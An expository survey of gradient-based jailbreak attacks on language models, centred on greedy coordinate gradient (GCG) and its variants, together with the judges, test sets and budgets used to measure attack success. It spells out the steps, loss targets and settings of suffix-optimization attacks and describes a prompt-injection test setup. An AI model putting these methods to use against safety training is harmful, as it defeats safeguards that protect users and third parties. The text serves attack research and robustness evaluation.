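# Gradient access and optimization-based jailbreaks of language models

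## Model access, gradients and how jailbreaks are measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it should refuse. People found the first jailbreaks by hand, trying role-plays and odd phrasings until one worked. Since 2023, researchers have also used numerical optimization. They choose a number that falls as the model comes closer to complying, then search for text that lowers it. Anyone with a copy of the model can guide this search with gradients, which give the rate at which the number changes with each part of the input. Attackers who see only the model's replies have to search by trial and error.

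Specialists disagree about how much gradients improve on search without them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that attacks using a model's internals are more effective and more efficient. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. Their view carries some weight because Nasr and Carlini both helped develop the best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap in a string added after the request.

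### From tokens to a loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw one at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens.

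Developers then train the model further so that it declines harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. This training makes the first words of an apology likely after such a request and the first words of an answer unlikely. The probability of an answer remains above zero, so an attacker can try to raise it.

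Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, turned this into a number to minimize. They chose an opening for the reply that agrees to the request and restates it. The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

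L = −log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_H)

If an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. If a suffix raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.4.

The attack targets the opening of a compliant answer because targeting a full harmful answer would fix one wording where many would do, and would tie the attack to one request. Targeting only the first token would be too loose, since a suffix that changed the subject could also produce an agreeable first word. Targeting the opening relies on the model continuing once it has begun to agree. The model can still produce the opening and then refuse, so a low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak.

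### What the gradient predicts

A gradient is a set of slopes. One backward pass, which works through the model's layers in reverse, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every number in every embedding. From these slopes, the attacker learns which way to move each embedding to lower the loss and how fast the loss will fall at first, but not how it will change further along.

Suppose that a suffix has one free slot and that an embedding is a single number, e, instead of several thousand. The token now in the slot has e = 0, and the loss is L(e) = 3 − e + e²/2. The slope at e = 0 is −1, so the straight-line prediction for any other token is 3 − e. Token A, at e = 1, has a predicted loss of 2, and token B, at e = 2.5, has a predicted loss of 0.5, so B looks better. But when the attacker tries each token in the model, the actual loss is 2.5 for A and 3.625 for B, which is worse than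 the original token's loss of 3. The probability of the chosen opening is 5% with the original token, 8% with A, and under 3% with B.

An attacker working on an image can handle the same curve because a pixel can change by a very small amount. At e = 0.1, the predicted loss is 2.9 and the true loss is 2.905. The attacker takes that step, computes a new gradient and repeats until the slope reaches zero at e = 1. Text has no token at e = 0.1, so each step jumps to another token's embedding, which is often too far away for the linear prediction to be accurate. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that GCG requires five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

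In a real model, the attacker gets one of these predictions for every vocabulary token at every slot. Zou and colleagues call each prediction a "linearized approximation" of the swap. Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta used throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With a 20-token suffix, a single backward pass therefore ranks 640,000 possible swaps. Without gradients, the attacker has to run the model separately to learn about each one. The gradient thus provides many predictions for little compute, but their quality is doubtful. How useful they are depends on how much the attacker could achieve by using the same compute to test swaps directly.

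### Three levels of access

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and internals and can compute gradients. Grey-box access provides a numerical signal, such as token probabilities or a loss, but no gradients. The attacker can tell whether replacing a token in the prompt helped, even if the model still refuses, but only by trying the replacement. Black-box access provides only the reply, or only a notice that a filter blocked the request, so the attacker can't tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

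Researchers define these access levels differently, which affects how their results should be read. Nasr and colleagues class an attacker who sees token probabilities as black-box "with logits". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes probabilities as grey-box access, along with neuron activations and the ability to fine-tune the model on custom data. Jain and colleagues call an attacker "gray-box" if they lack the model's parameters and key parts of the defense, so such an attacker may get no numerical signal at all. Casper and colleagues add an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any computation on the model, including gradients, but cannot copy its weights. Outside evaluators seldom get that much access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party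 access to leading systems is often limited to a black-box interface.

Jain and colleagues point out that someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away, and so has no need for a white-box jailbreak that searches for an adversarial suffix. Gradients therefore matter less for breaking a model one already holds than for measuring its robustness or preparing attacks to try on models one does not hold.

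### Test sets and judges

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack gets a reply that a judge counts as compliance. Most of the requests come from three test sets.

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 harmful instructions, plus 500 harmful strings that the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly. It contains near-duplicates, so later studies often use a subset of 50 instructions.
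- HarmBench has 510 behaviors, 110 of which involve images. Mazeika and colleagues set 100 aside for development, so that nobody tunes an attack on the requests that will score it.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful behaviors, just over half of them new, and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to catch models that refuse too much.

The judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded may be a word list, a model or a person. A word list counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is inaccurate. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automated judges with the majority vote. The word list agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and counted as successful 64.2% of the replies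 that were not. Llama-3-70B, a general model, agreed 90.7% of the time and had a false positive rate of 11.6%. Word-list results can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generates could shift the measured success rate by up to 30%.

The worst case on record is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). The team translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three open models and translated the replies back. This attack scored 96.0% under the word list, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% under a model judge, the lowest. The team read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

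Two model judges can score the same reply differently without either being wrong, because they apply different standards. The HarmBench classifier counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful jailbreak, even if the model's code has bugs, to keep the model's skill separate from its safety. The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) is meant to measure how useful a reply would be to an attacker. It gives a refusal zero and any other reply (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets 0.625, which counts as a successful jailbreak if the cut-off is 0.5.

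In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six automated judges on 400 replies that people had labeled. JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels most often, at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. The developers of JADES also built that set of replies, but JADES came first on a second set too.

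Even a good judge leaves a bias. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge passes and FPR is the share of failures that it passes by mistake. At an FPR of 11.6%, an attack that never worked would still score about 12%. The error need not be the same for every attack, either. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that meaningless suffixes, the typical product of gradient search, are more likely to draw confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. If they are right, published comparisons flatter gradient attacks.

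GCG's own record on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gives a sense of the spread:

| Study | Requests | Judge | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Refusal word list | 56% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench | Trained classifier | 31.8% |
| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | 3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Refusal word list | 34% |
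| Nguyen and colleagues | Same replies | Fine-tuned classifier | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Same replies | Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | 18% |

The requests and settings differ between studies, so most of these rows don't show the effect of the judge alone. In the last three, only the judge differs, and the result ranges from 4% to 34%.

### The budget behind a success rate

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

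Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that varying the sampling settings of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an 89% success rate, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this comparison had kept the best of 392 replies per request for the sampling method but allowed GCG only one. They then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to the smaller Llama 2 fifty times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. I would not read too much into the exact figure, since some of the supposedly harmful requests were as mild as asking for tips on adult dating apps. But Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar with AdvBench requests at an ordinary temperature. With one plain try per request, the success rate was zero according to all three of their judges. With a hundred tries, it was 100% by word list, 50% by the Qwen3 judge and roughly 42%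 by an informal reading by hand.

Query counts alone are not enough to compare jailbreak methods when one of them uses gradients. On Vicuna, another open chat model, Chao and colleagues list GCG at 80% success with 256,000 queries per request, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, at 69% with 34. These counts measure different things. GCG's queries are mostly evaluations of the loss on the attacker's own copy of the model, which no provider would see. PAIR's are target calls, meaning requests sent to the model under attack for one reply each, and every call also requires work from the rewriting model. Target calls matter to an attacker who worries about getting caught, while one who worries about the computing bill will care about floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of arithmetic that does not depend on the hardware. The two methods can rank differently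 on these measures.

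## Greedy coordinate gradient: the 2023 suffix attack

Zou and colleagues built GCG mostly from existing ideas. Researchers had already used gradients to rank character and word swaps, and people who jailbroke models by hand knew that once a response begins with agreement, the model tends to comply. The combination worked on safety-trained models, where earlier text optimizers had almost always failed.

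### HotFlip, AutoPrompt and the optimizers that failed

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to fool text classifiers by changing a few characters. The obvious way is to try every character at every position and run the classifier each time. They found a way to estimate all of these changes from one forward and one backward pass. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character in the alphabet, holding a one for the character present and zeros elsewhere. The backward pass gives a slope for every entry. Replacing character a with character b moves a's entry from one to zero and b's from zero to one, so

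predicted change in loss = slope for b − slope for a

HotFlip uses this prediction to choose swaps. Combined with a beam search, which tracks several partly altered texts at once, it made a news classifier assign the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same slopes for a harmless purpose: to find words that, when added to an input, bring out what a model has already learned, such as how to tell whether a film review is positive. At each step, the method chose one position, listed the tokens predicted to work best there, ran the model on each and kept the best. The resulting prompts read like random words, but on film reviews they raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4%. Testing each listed token guards against bad predictions. In the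 earlier example, HotFlip would choose token B, while AutoPrompt would test both tokens and choose A.

Neither team attacked a model trained to refuse. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested ARCA and GBDA, two of the best text optimizers of the time, on Vicuna. ARCA is a refinement of AutoPrompt. GBDA keeps probabilities over tokens at each position and adjusts them by gradient descent. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in 6% to 8% of attempts, depending on where the tokens were in the prompt, and GBDA in at most 1%.

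That could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, using problems they had already solved by brute force, so each was known to have a solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attacks were too weak to measure robustness and conjectured, a month before GCG came out, that a better text optimizer would break aligned models.

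*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third optimizer, PEZ, which is meant to recover the small steps that make gradient descent work on images. As *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) explains, PEZ keeps a list of embeddings that need not match any real token. At each step it rounds them to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded embeddings. Small changes can then add up until the rounding produces a different token. When Zou and colleagues attacked Llama 2 one request at a time, neither PEZ nor GBDA succeeded on any request, even with 16 parallel starts for each.

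### One step of GCG

The attacker starts with a request, an agreeable opening for the reply, and a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens, and tries to lower the loss for that opening.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the request with the current suffix. On Llama 2, this gives a slope for each of the 640,000 possible swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. This leaves a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
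3. Draw 512 swaps from the shortlist, each time picking a position at random and then a token at random from that position's list.
4. Run the model forward on the 512 altered suffixes and compute the actual loss of each.
5. Adopt the suffix with the lowest loss and return to the first step.

Zou and colleagues ran this for 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 loss evaluations. Testing every possible swap would take more than twice that many for a single step. There are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes, so the search covers almost none of them.

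GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. The top-ranked token at a position has the same chance of being in the batch as the token ranked 256th, and GCG then uses forward passes to choose between them. The shortlist may not be much better than a random one. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that GCG did not significantly outperform an unguided greedy search with the same number of steps and candidates.

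Although GCG is called greedy, a step can increase the loss. The current suffix is not one of the 512 candidates, so the attacker adopts the best candidate even if its loss is higher than before. This can help the search escape a local minimum. But the last suffix of a run may not be the best one, so it makes sense to record the suffix with the lowest loss.

GCG makes a change to AutoPrompt that Zou and colleagues describe as seemingly minor. AutoPrompt picks one position first and runs all of a step's tests there, while GCG spreads its tests over the whole suffix. If the chosen position already holds a good token, an AutoPrompt step achieves little, whereas GCG can look for an improvement at the 19 other positions. Zou and colleagues' comparison may exaggerate this advantage, because it gave both methods a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512. Taken literally, those settings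 force AutoPrompt to repeat at least half of its tests, since a single position offers only 256 different swaps.

### Training one suffix on many requests

A suffix found this way is optimized for one request. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues trained on 25 requests, each with its own agreeable opening. They scaled each request's gradient to the same length, so that none dominated, and added the gradients together before making the shortlist. From the 512 candidates, they then chose the one with the lowest total loss across the requests. Testing a candidate takes one forward pass per request, so a step that uses all 25 requests needs 12,800 passes instead of 512.

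The search began with one of the 25 requests and added the next only when the suffix worked on every request so far. This gave better results than optimizing for all 25 at once. The sums can also run over several models that share a vocabulary, and some suffixes trained this way worked on commercial chatbots.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested the four optimizers on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 20 free tokens and 500 steps for each. The table gives success rates in percent. The exact-string rows use AdvBench's harmful strings. The universal rows are for a single suffix trained on 25 requests and tested on 100 held-out requests.

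| Task | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna-7B | 0 | 0 | 25 | 88 |
| Exact string | Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Single request | Vicuna-7B | 4 | 11 | 95 | 99 |
| Single request | Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 56 |
| Universal suffix | Vicuna-7B | 6 | 3 | 98 | 98 |
| Universal suffix | Llama 2 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 84 |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is clearest when the target is an exact string, because the attacker has to control every word of the output. On ordinary requests to Vicuna the two are about equal, probably because Vicuna is so easy to jailbreak that either method is good enough. The 11-point gap for single requests on Llama 2 is weak evidence at best, since a sample of 100 requests could produce it by chance. The gap between 84% and 35% is much larger, but each figure is for one suffix from one training run, and another run could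 have given a different result.

### How a universal suffix could beat tailored ones

On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes tailored to a single request worked on 56%. The universal suffix is also a string of 20 tokens, so a tailored search could have found it. If the universal suffix works on a request and the tailored search finds nothing, the search has missed or passed over a working suffix. ARCA's failures on GPT-2 were of the same kind.

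The universal search's larger budget, up to 25 times as many forward passes, may have helped it, as may its better starting points. By the time the tenth request was added, the suffix already worked on nine others, while each tailored search began from placeholders. There is later evidence that the starting point matters a great deal. I-GCG, a variant by Jia and colleagues, first finds a suffix for an easy request and then uses it to start on harder ones. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that I-GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 100% with this kind of start and 68% from a fixed suffix, even though the fixed start had 1,000 steps per request instead of 500.

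Suffixes tailored to one request may also fit their target too closely. The search can exploit an accident of the request's wording to produce the agreeable opening, after which the model refuses anyway. Xu and colleagues describe this as a common failure of GCG. A suffix that has to produce 25 different openings can't depend on such accidents. Zou and colleagues noticed that parts of some suffixes could be read as instructions about how to begin the reply, and that this seemed more common with training on more requests and models. Their evidence was anecdotal, but it fits the idea that training on many requests leads the search to more general suffixes.

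Luck may also have contributed to the 2023 figure of 84%. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained universal GCG suffixes on the same Llama 2 model with three random seeds and averaged 43.7%, about half as much. They used smaller batches of 128 swaps, HarmBench requests and a trained classifier as the judge, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an ordinary run would probably score below 84%.

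### Changing how the search picks its swaps

Most later variants keep the basic loop and change one part of it. MAC, by Zhang and Wei, adds momentum. It ranks swaps by a blend of the current gradient and those from earlier steps, so a single noisy gradient has less influence. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports attack success rates on Llama 2 of 56% for MAC and 54% for plain GCG. The test used a 50-request subset of AdvBench, so the difference is one request.

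Li and colleagues improved GCG by changing how it chooses positions. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, they found that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own slopes were positive. A likely reason is that HotFlip's formula subtracts the outgoing token's slope from the incoming token's, so a positive outgoing slope increases the predicted fall in the loss. GCG doesn't use this information, because it compares tokens only within a position and then picks positions at random. Li and colleagues' variant, MAGIC, considers only positions where the current token has a positive slope. At each step it changes as many tokens as the square root of the number of eligible positions, so with 16 eligible positions it changes four. MAGIC reached 74% on Llama 2 and ran up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG. I-GCG's method of changing several tokens at once reached 72% in the same comparison.

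Xu and colleagues object to the ranking itself. The predicted fall in loss depends on the length of the jump between two embeddings as well as its direction. Suppose the loss falls fastest toward the right, token C lies one unit to the right of the current token, and token D lies two units to the right and three units up. The prediction counts only the distance to the right, so D scores twice as high as C. But most of the jump to D is upward, where the gradient predicts no fall in loss, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the jump gets longer. Xu and colleagues first keep the tokens that lie in the best direction, then consider the size of the predicted fall. On Llama 2, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 requests, so the gain may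 amount to two extra successes.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sampling tokens with probabilities that depend on their gradients, instead of taking only the top 256. Xu and colleagues ran a version of GCG with this kind of sampling as a control, and its success rate stayed at 55%.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant of GCG that skips the backward pass and estimates the gradient from one of the model's intermediate layers. At GCG's original settings, this can save only a small part of the computation, because each step has one backward pass and 512 forward passes.

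### Many short runs and a different position

Xiao and colleagues' method, BOSS, divides the same 500 steps among several runs. It makes ten separate runs of 30 steps, then continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each. When BOSS was used with GCG, the success rate of a universal suffix on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

Part of the gain comes from how BOSS picks suffixes. The usual loss is averaged over the training requests and never reaches zero for any of them, so the search can keep lowering the loss for requests on which the attack already succeeds. BOSS also uses the number of requests with a loss below a threshold and the average loss of the hardest requests. The success rate was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used these extra measures only to choose which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only to choose the final suffix. A single long run of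 GCG evidently misses many good suffixes, and the average loss is a poor guide to which suffix is best.

The same experiments show that the ranking of these methods can depend on whether the suffixes are tailored or universal. I-GCG, which reached 100% on Llama 2 with tailored suffixes, scored 29.8% on that model as a universal attack, below plain GCG.

An attacker can also put the optimized tokens before the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested GCG with both prefixes and suffixes on 100 AdvBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. Neither position was better in general. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, prefixes succeeded 60% of the time and suffixes 45%. On Mistral-7B, prefixes succeeded 71% of the time and suffixes 94%. The rates on Llama 2 were close, at 35% for prefixes and 40% for suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each optimized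 string at the other end of the prompt and counted a success if either placement worked. For strings optimized as prefixes, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, partly because the attacker got a second try.

### Better targets

The choice of target opening may matter more than the method for choosing token swaps. I-GCG's target has the model describe its own answer as harmful. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the attack harder, because safety training makes such a statement especially unlikely. They use a plainer opening and a two-stage loss. The first stage rewards the opening and penalizes refusals that follow it. Once the model produces the opening, the second stage penalizes the harmless continuation it just wrote, which pushes the search toward a different one.

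Xu and colleagues' full method, TAO-Attack, succeeded on every request in their small Llama 2 test, taking 243 steps on average. When they switched back to I-GCG's kind of target, success fell to 65% and the average rose to 716 steps. Their new ranking rule had achieved the same success rate with this target and the ordinary loss, so the two-stage loss seems to have helped only when the model could be brought to say the target fairly easily.

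Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, replace the fixed target with one that changes during the attack. They sample replies from the attacked model itself, given the request and the current suffix, and score them for harmfulness, relevance and a few other qualities. The best reply becomes the target for the next ten or so steps, and then they sample again. The model already gives these replies some probability, so the suffix doesn't have to change the model's output as much. If the attack stalls, the program samples more replies or lengthens the suffix. By default, they optimize the suffix with a method adapted from COLD-Attack, an earlier attack, rather than with GCG's token swaps, so their results are better evidence about the choice of target than about GCG.

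### Results on newer models

Newer open models have not been consistently harder to attack. Starting from a fixed suffix, Xu and colleagues jailbroke Qwen2.5-7B on every request in an average of 21 steps. Llama 2, from 2023, took 305 steps, and the attack failed on 8% of requests. I-GCG also reached a 100% success rate on the Qwen model, in 66 steps. With ordinary GCG suffixes, Eddoubi and colleagues succeeded on only 45% of requests against that model and 11% against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model. The requests and judges also differed, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the improved attacks.

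Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a reply over repeated passes, while ordinary models write from left to right. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) found the original GCG inefficient and unsuitable for diffusion models. The paper's modified attack set target phrases at chosen places in the reply and worked through the suffix positions in order instead of sampling them at random.

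Xiu and colleagues ran the widest test and report 100% success on 40 open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their attack needed an average of about 14 rounds of ten steps and a suffix of only seven tokens. On four of these models, the strongest of the older gradient attacks averaged 53.2%. However, they judged success with a scorer that rates much the same qualities as the one that picks the attack's targets. This favors their method over the older ones, which never optimized for those qualities. The 100% result would be more convincing if an independent judge had confirmed it.

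## Removing the gradient from the suffix attack

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and forward passes to choose among them. All four optimizers in Zou and colleagues' 2023 comparison used gradients, so we can't tell from their success rates how much each part of the step contributes. Replacing the gradient's shortlist with a random one, while keeping the forward passes, would test this. If the search does equally well, an attacker who can measure the loss but can't compute its gradient is at no disadvantage.

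### A matched test

*May I have your Attention?* reports such a test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for its user, such as a web page. The researchers took 50 random examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with accompanying text. They added an instruction to each text telling the model to print one harmless word, and followed that instruction with 20 tokens that the attack could change. The loss was the negative log probability of that word.

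They then ran two searches on every example. Both searches took 500 steps, tested 512 single-token swaps per step, and started from the same random tokens. GCG drew its swaps from the 256 tokens per position with the most favorable gradients, while the unguided search drew from 256 random ones. The team subtracted the lowest loss the unguided search reached from the lowest GCG reached, so a negative difference favors GCG.

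With one run of each search per example, the difference averaged 0.7, slightly in favor of the unguided search, with a standard deviation of 8.4 across examples. When the team averaged five runs from different starting points, the mean was −0.2 and the standard deviation 2.5. One search often beat the other by a wide margin on a single run, but averaging mostly removed these margins, which would not have happened if gradients reliably helped on some examples and hurt on others. Chance alone would reduce the standard deviation from 8.4 to about 3.8 over five runs, which is still higher than the observed 2.5.

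The test can't exclude a modest benefit. With 50 examples, the standard error of the final mean is about 0.35, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.5. Lowering the loss by 0.9 makes the target word about 2.5 times as likely.

### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

The paper does not name the model used in this comparison. The setup copies the evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions inside text marked as data. SecAlign reduced GCG's success to about zero in its developers' tests. If the team used a model with that training, both searches may have made little progress and looked equally good for that reason. The team reported losses for this test but no success rates, so it is unclear how often either search worked.

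The targets also differ. A jailbreak has to make the model produce a whole opening that safety training has made unlikely, whereas here the injected instruction is already a request for the target word. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt in 2023 was clearest when the attacker had to control every word of the output. A test with a one-word target may therefore understate how much choosing better swaps helps.

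In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) tested token gradients on jailbreaks and concluded that they offer "only marginal improvement over random token selection". They also proved that GCG's top-ranked token is the best choice if the loss is linear. On this account, GCG uses the gradient's linear prediction correctly, but the prediction is poor because token embeddings can be far apart.

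Wang and colleagues also proved that finding the best input for an arbitrary model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They did this by showing that a two-layer network can encode a logic problem already known to be NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that Llama 2 is hard to attack, but it suggests that an efficient attack has to exploit something particular about the model.

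### Where the helpful swaps rank

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) checked the gradient's predictions one swap at a time. Its task was feature visualization, the search for a short prompt that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, here Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. The task involves no refusals, but GCG can search for such prompts the same way it searches for jailbreaks.

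For each of 50 features, they revisited the intermediate prompts from GCG's best and worst runs. They generated 64 new swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and another 64 from tokens with high probability under the model at the position being swapped. Then they recorded the gradient rank of every swap that improved the prompt.

Among the candidates the gradient shortlisted, a token near the bottom of the ranking was about as likely to help as one near the top. However, a disproportionate share of the total gain came from the top ranks. Since GCG adopts only the best candidate at each step, a few very good swaps can matter more than many slightly good ones.

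The shortlist can still be better than a random one even if improvements are spread evenly within it, because it contains only the top 1,024 of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the entire vocabulary, they found more improvements among the better-ranked ones. Among tokens to which the model assigned high probability, however, improvements clustered at both the top ranks and the very bottom. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting, which the gradient seems to systematically undervalue.

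Even an informative gradient can add little to a search that tests 512 swaps per step. If one random swap in 100 lowers the loss, 512 random candidates already have a 99.4% chance of including an improvement, so using a gradient to triple that share could gain little except a larger improvement. If only one random swap in 1,000 lowers the loss, tripling the share raises the chance from 40% to 79%. Gradients should therefore matter more when good swaps are rare or when the attacker can test only a few.

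Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG, limited to only 32 candidates per step, with BEAST, a gradient-free search that builds a prompt by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56.4% of 486 features. It did better on features in the early layers, while BEAST did better on those in the last layers. Their method starts with a search like BEAST's, then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps proposed by the model. It beat GCG on 70.4% of features and BEAST on 84.0%, but it differs from both in several other ways, so its advantage can't all be attributed to the gradient.

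Luck was also a large factor here. With three GCG runs from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst run was a fifth of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. Comparing one run of a guided search with one run of an unguided search could easily rank the two methods in the wrong order.

### Direction and distance

Xu and colleagues object that GCG's ranking rewards both long jumps and well-aimed ones, which helps to explain these measurements. In the earlier example, where the loss falls fastest toward the right, GCG ranks token D, two units to the right and three up, above token C, one unit to the right.

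To analyze the risk, Xu and colleagues assume that the slope of the loss can't change faster than some rate K. The new loss then obeys

new loss ≤ old loss − predicted fall + (K/2) × (length of the jump)²

Suppose the slope toward the right and K are both 1. For token C, the predicted fall is 1 and the last term is 0.5, so the loss must fall by at least 0.5. For token D, the predicted fall is 2, but the squared length is 13 and the last term is 6.5, so the loss could rise by as much as 4.5. GCG's ranking omits the last term, even though it grows with the square of the distance.

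Xu and colleagues first rank candidates by the cosine of the angle between the jump and the best direction, which is 1 for C and about 0.55 for D. The new ranking may have succeeded on only two more requests. But on requests where both methods succeeded, it lowered the loss faster during the first 500 steps, and with less variation, which also suggests that it works. Both methods had the same kind of gradient available, so GCG's ranking probably leaves some of the information in it unused.

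### What a better gradient is worth

The clearest evidence that gradients help with jailbreaks comes from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built MAGIC. They point out that if the gradient accurately predicted the effects of token swaps, an attacker could adopt the top-ranked token without testing hundreds of others, so they tried to correct the gradient.

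A language model passes information from layer to layer along two paths. A skip connection carries the numbers forward unchanged, while a module computes something from them and adds the result. The backward pass follows both paths and adds up their contributions to the gradient. The team found that in most layers of Llama 2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions. They halved the contribution from the modules and left the rest of GCG unchanged.

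On 100 AdvBench requests, this raised the attack success rate from 38% to 62%, according to the HarmBench classifier. The share of suffixes that produced the exact target opening rose from 54% to 72%. When the team reduced the contribution from the skip connections instead, both rates fell to zero.

These changes affected only the shortlist, so the shortlist matters. If GCG's success depended only on its forward passes, changing the gradient would have made no difference. But a distorted gradient can do worse than random choice by repeatedly proposing the same useless tokens, so the zero is less informative than it looks. The team didn't test a random shortlist, so their experiment doesn't rule out that GCG's ordinary gradient is little better than chance and that only the corrected one is useful.

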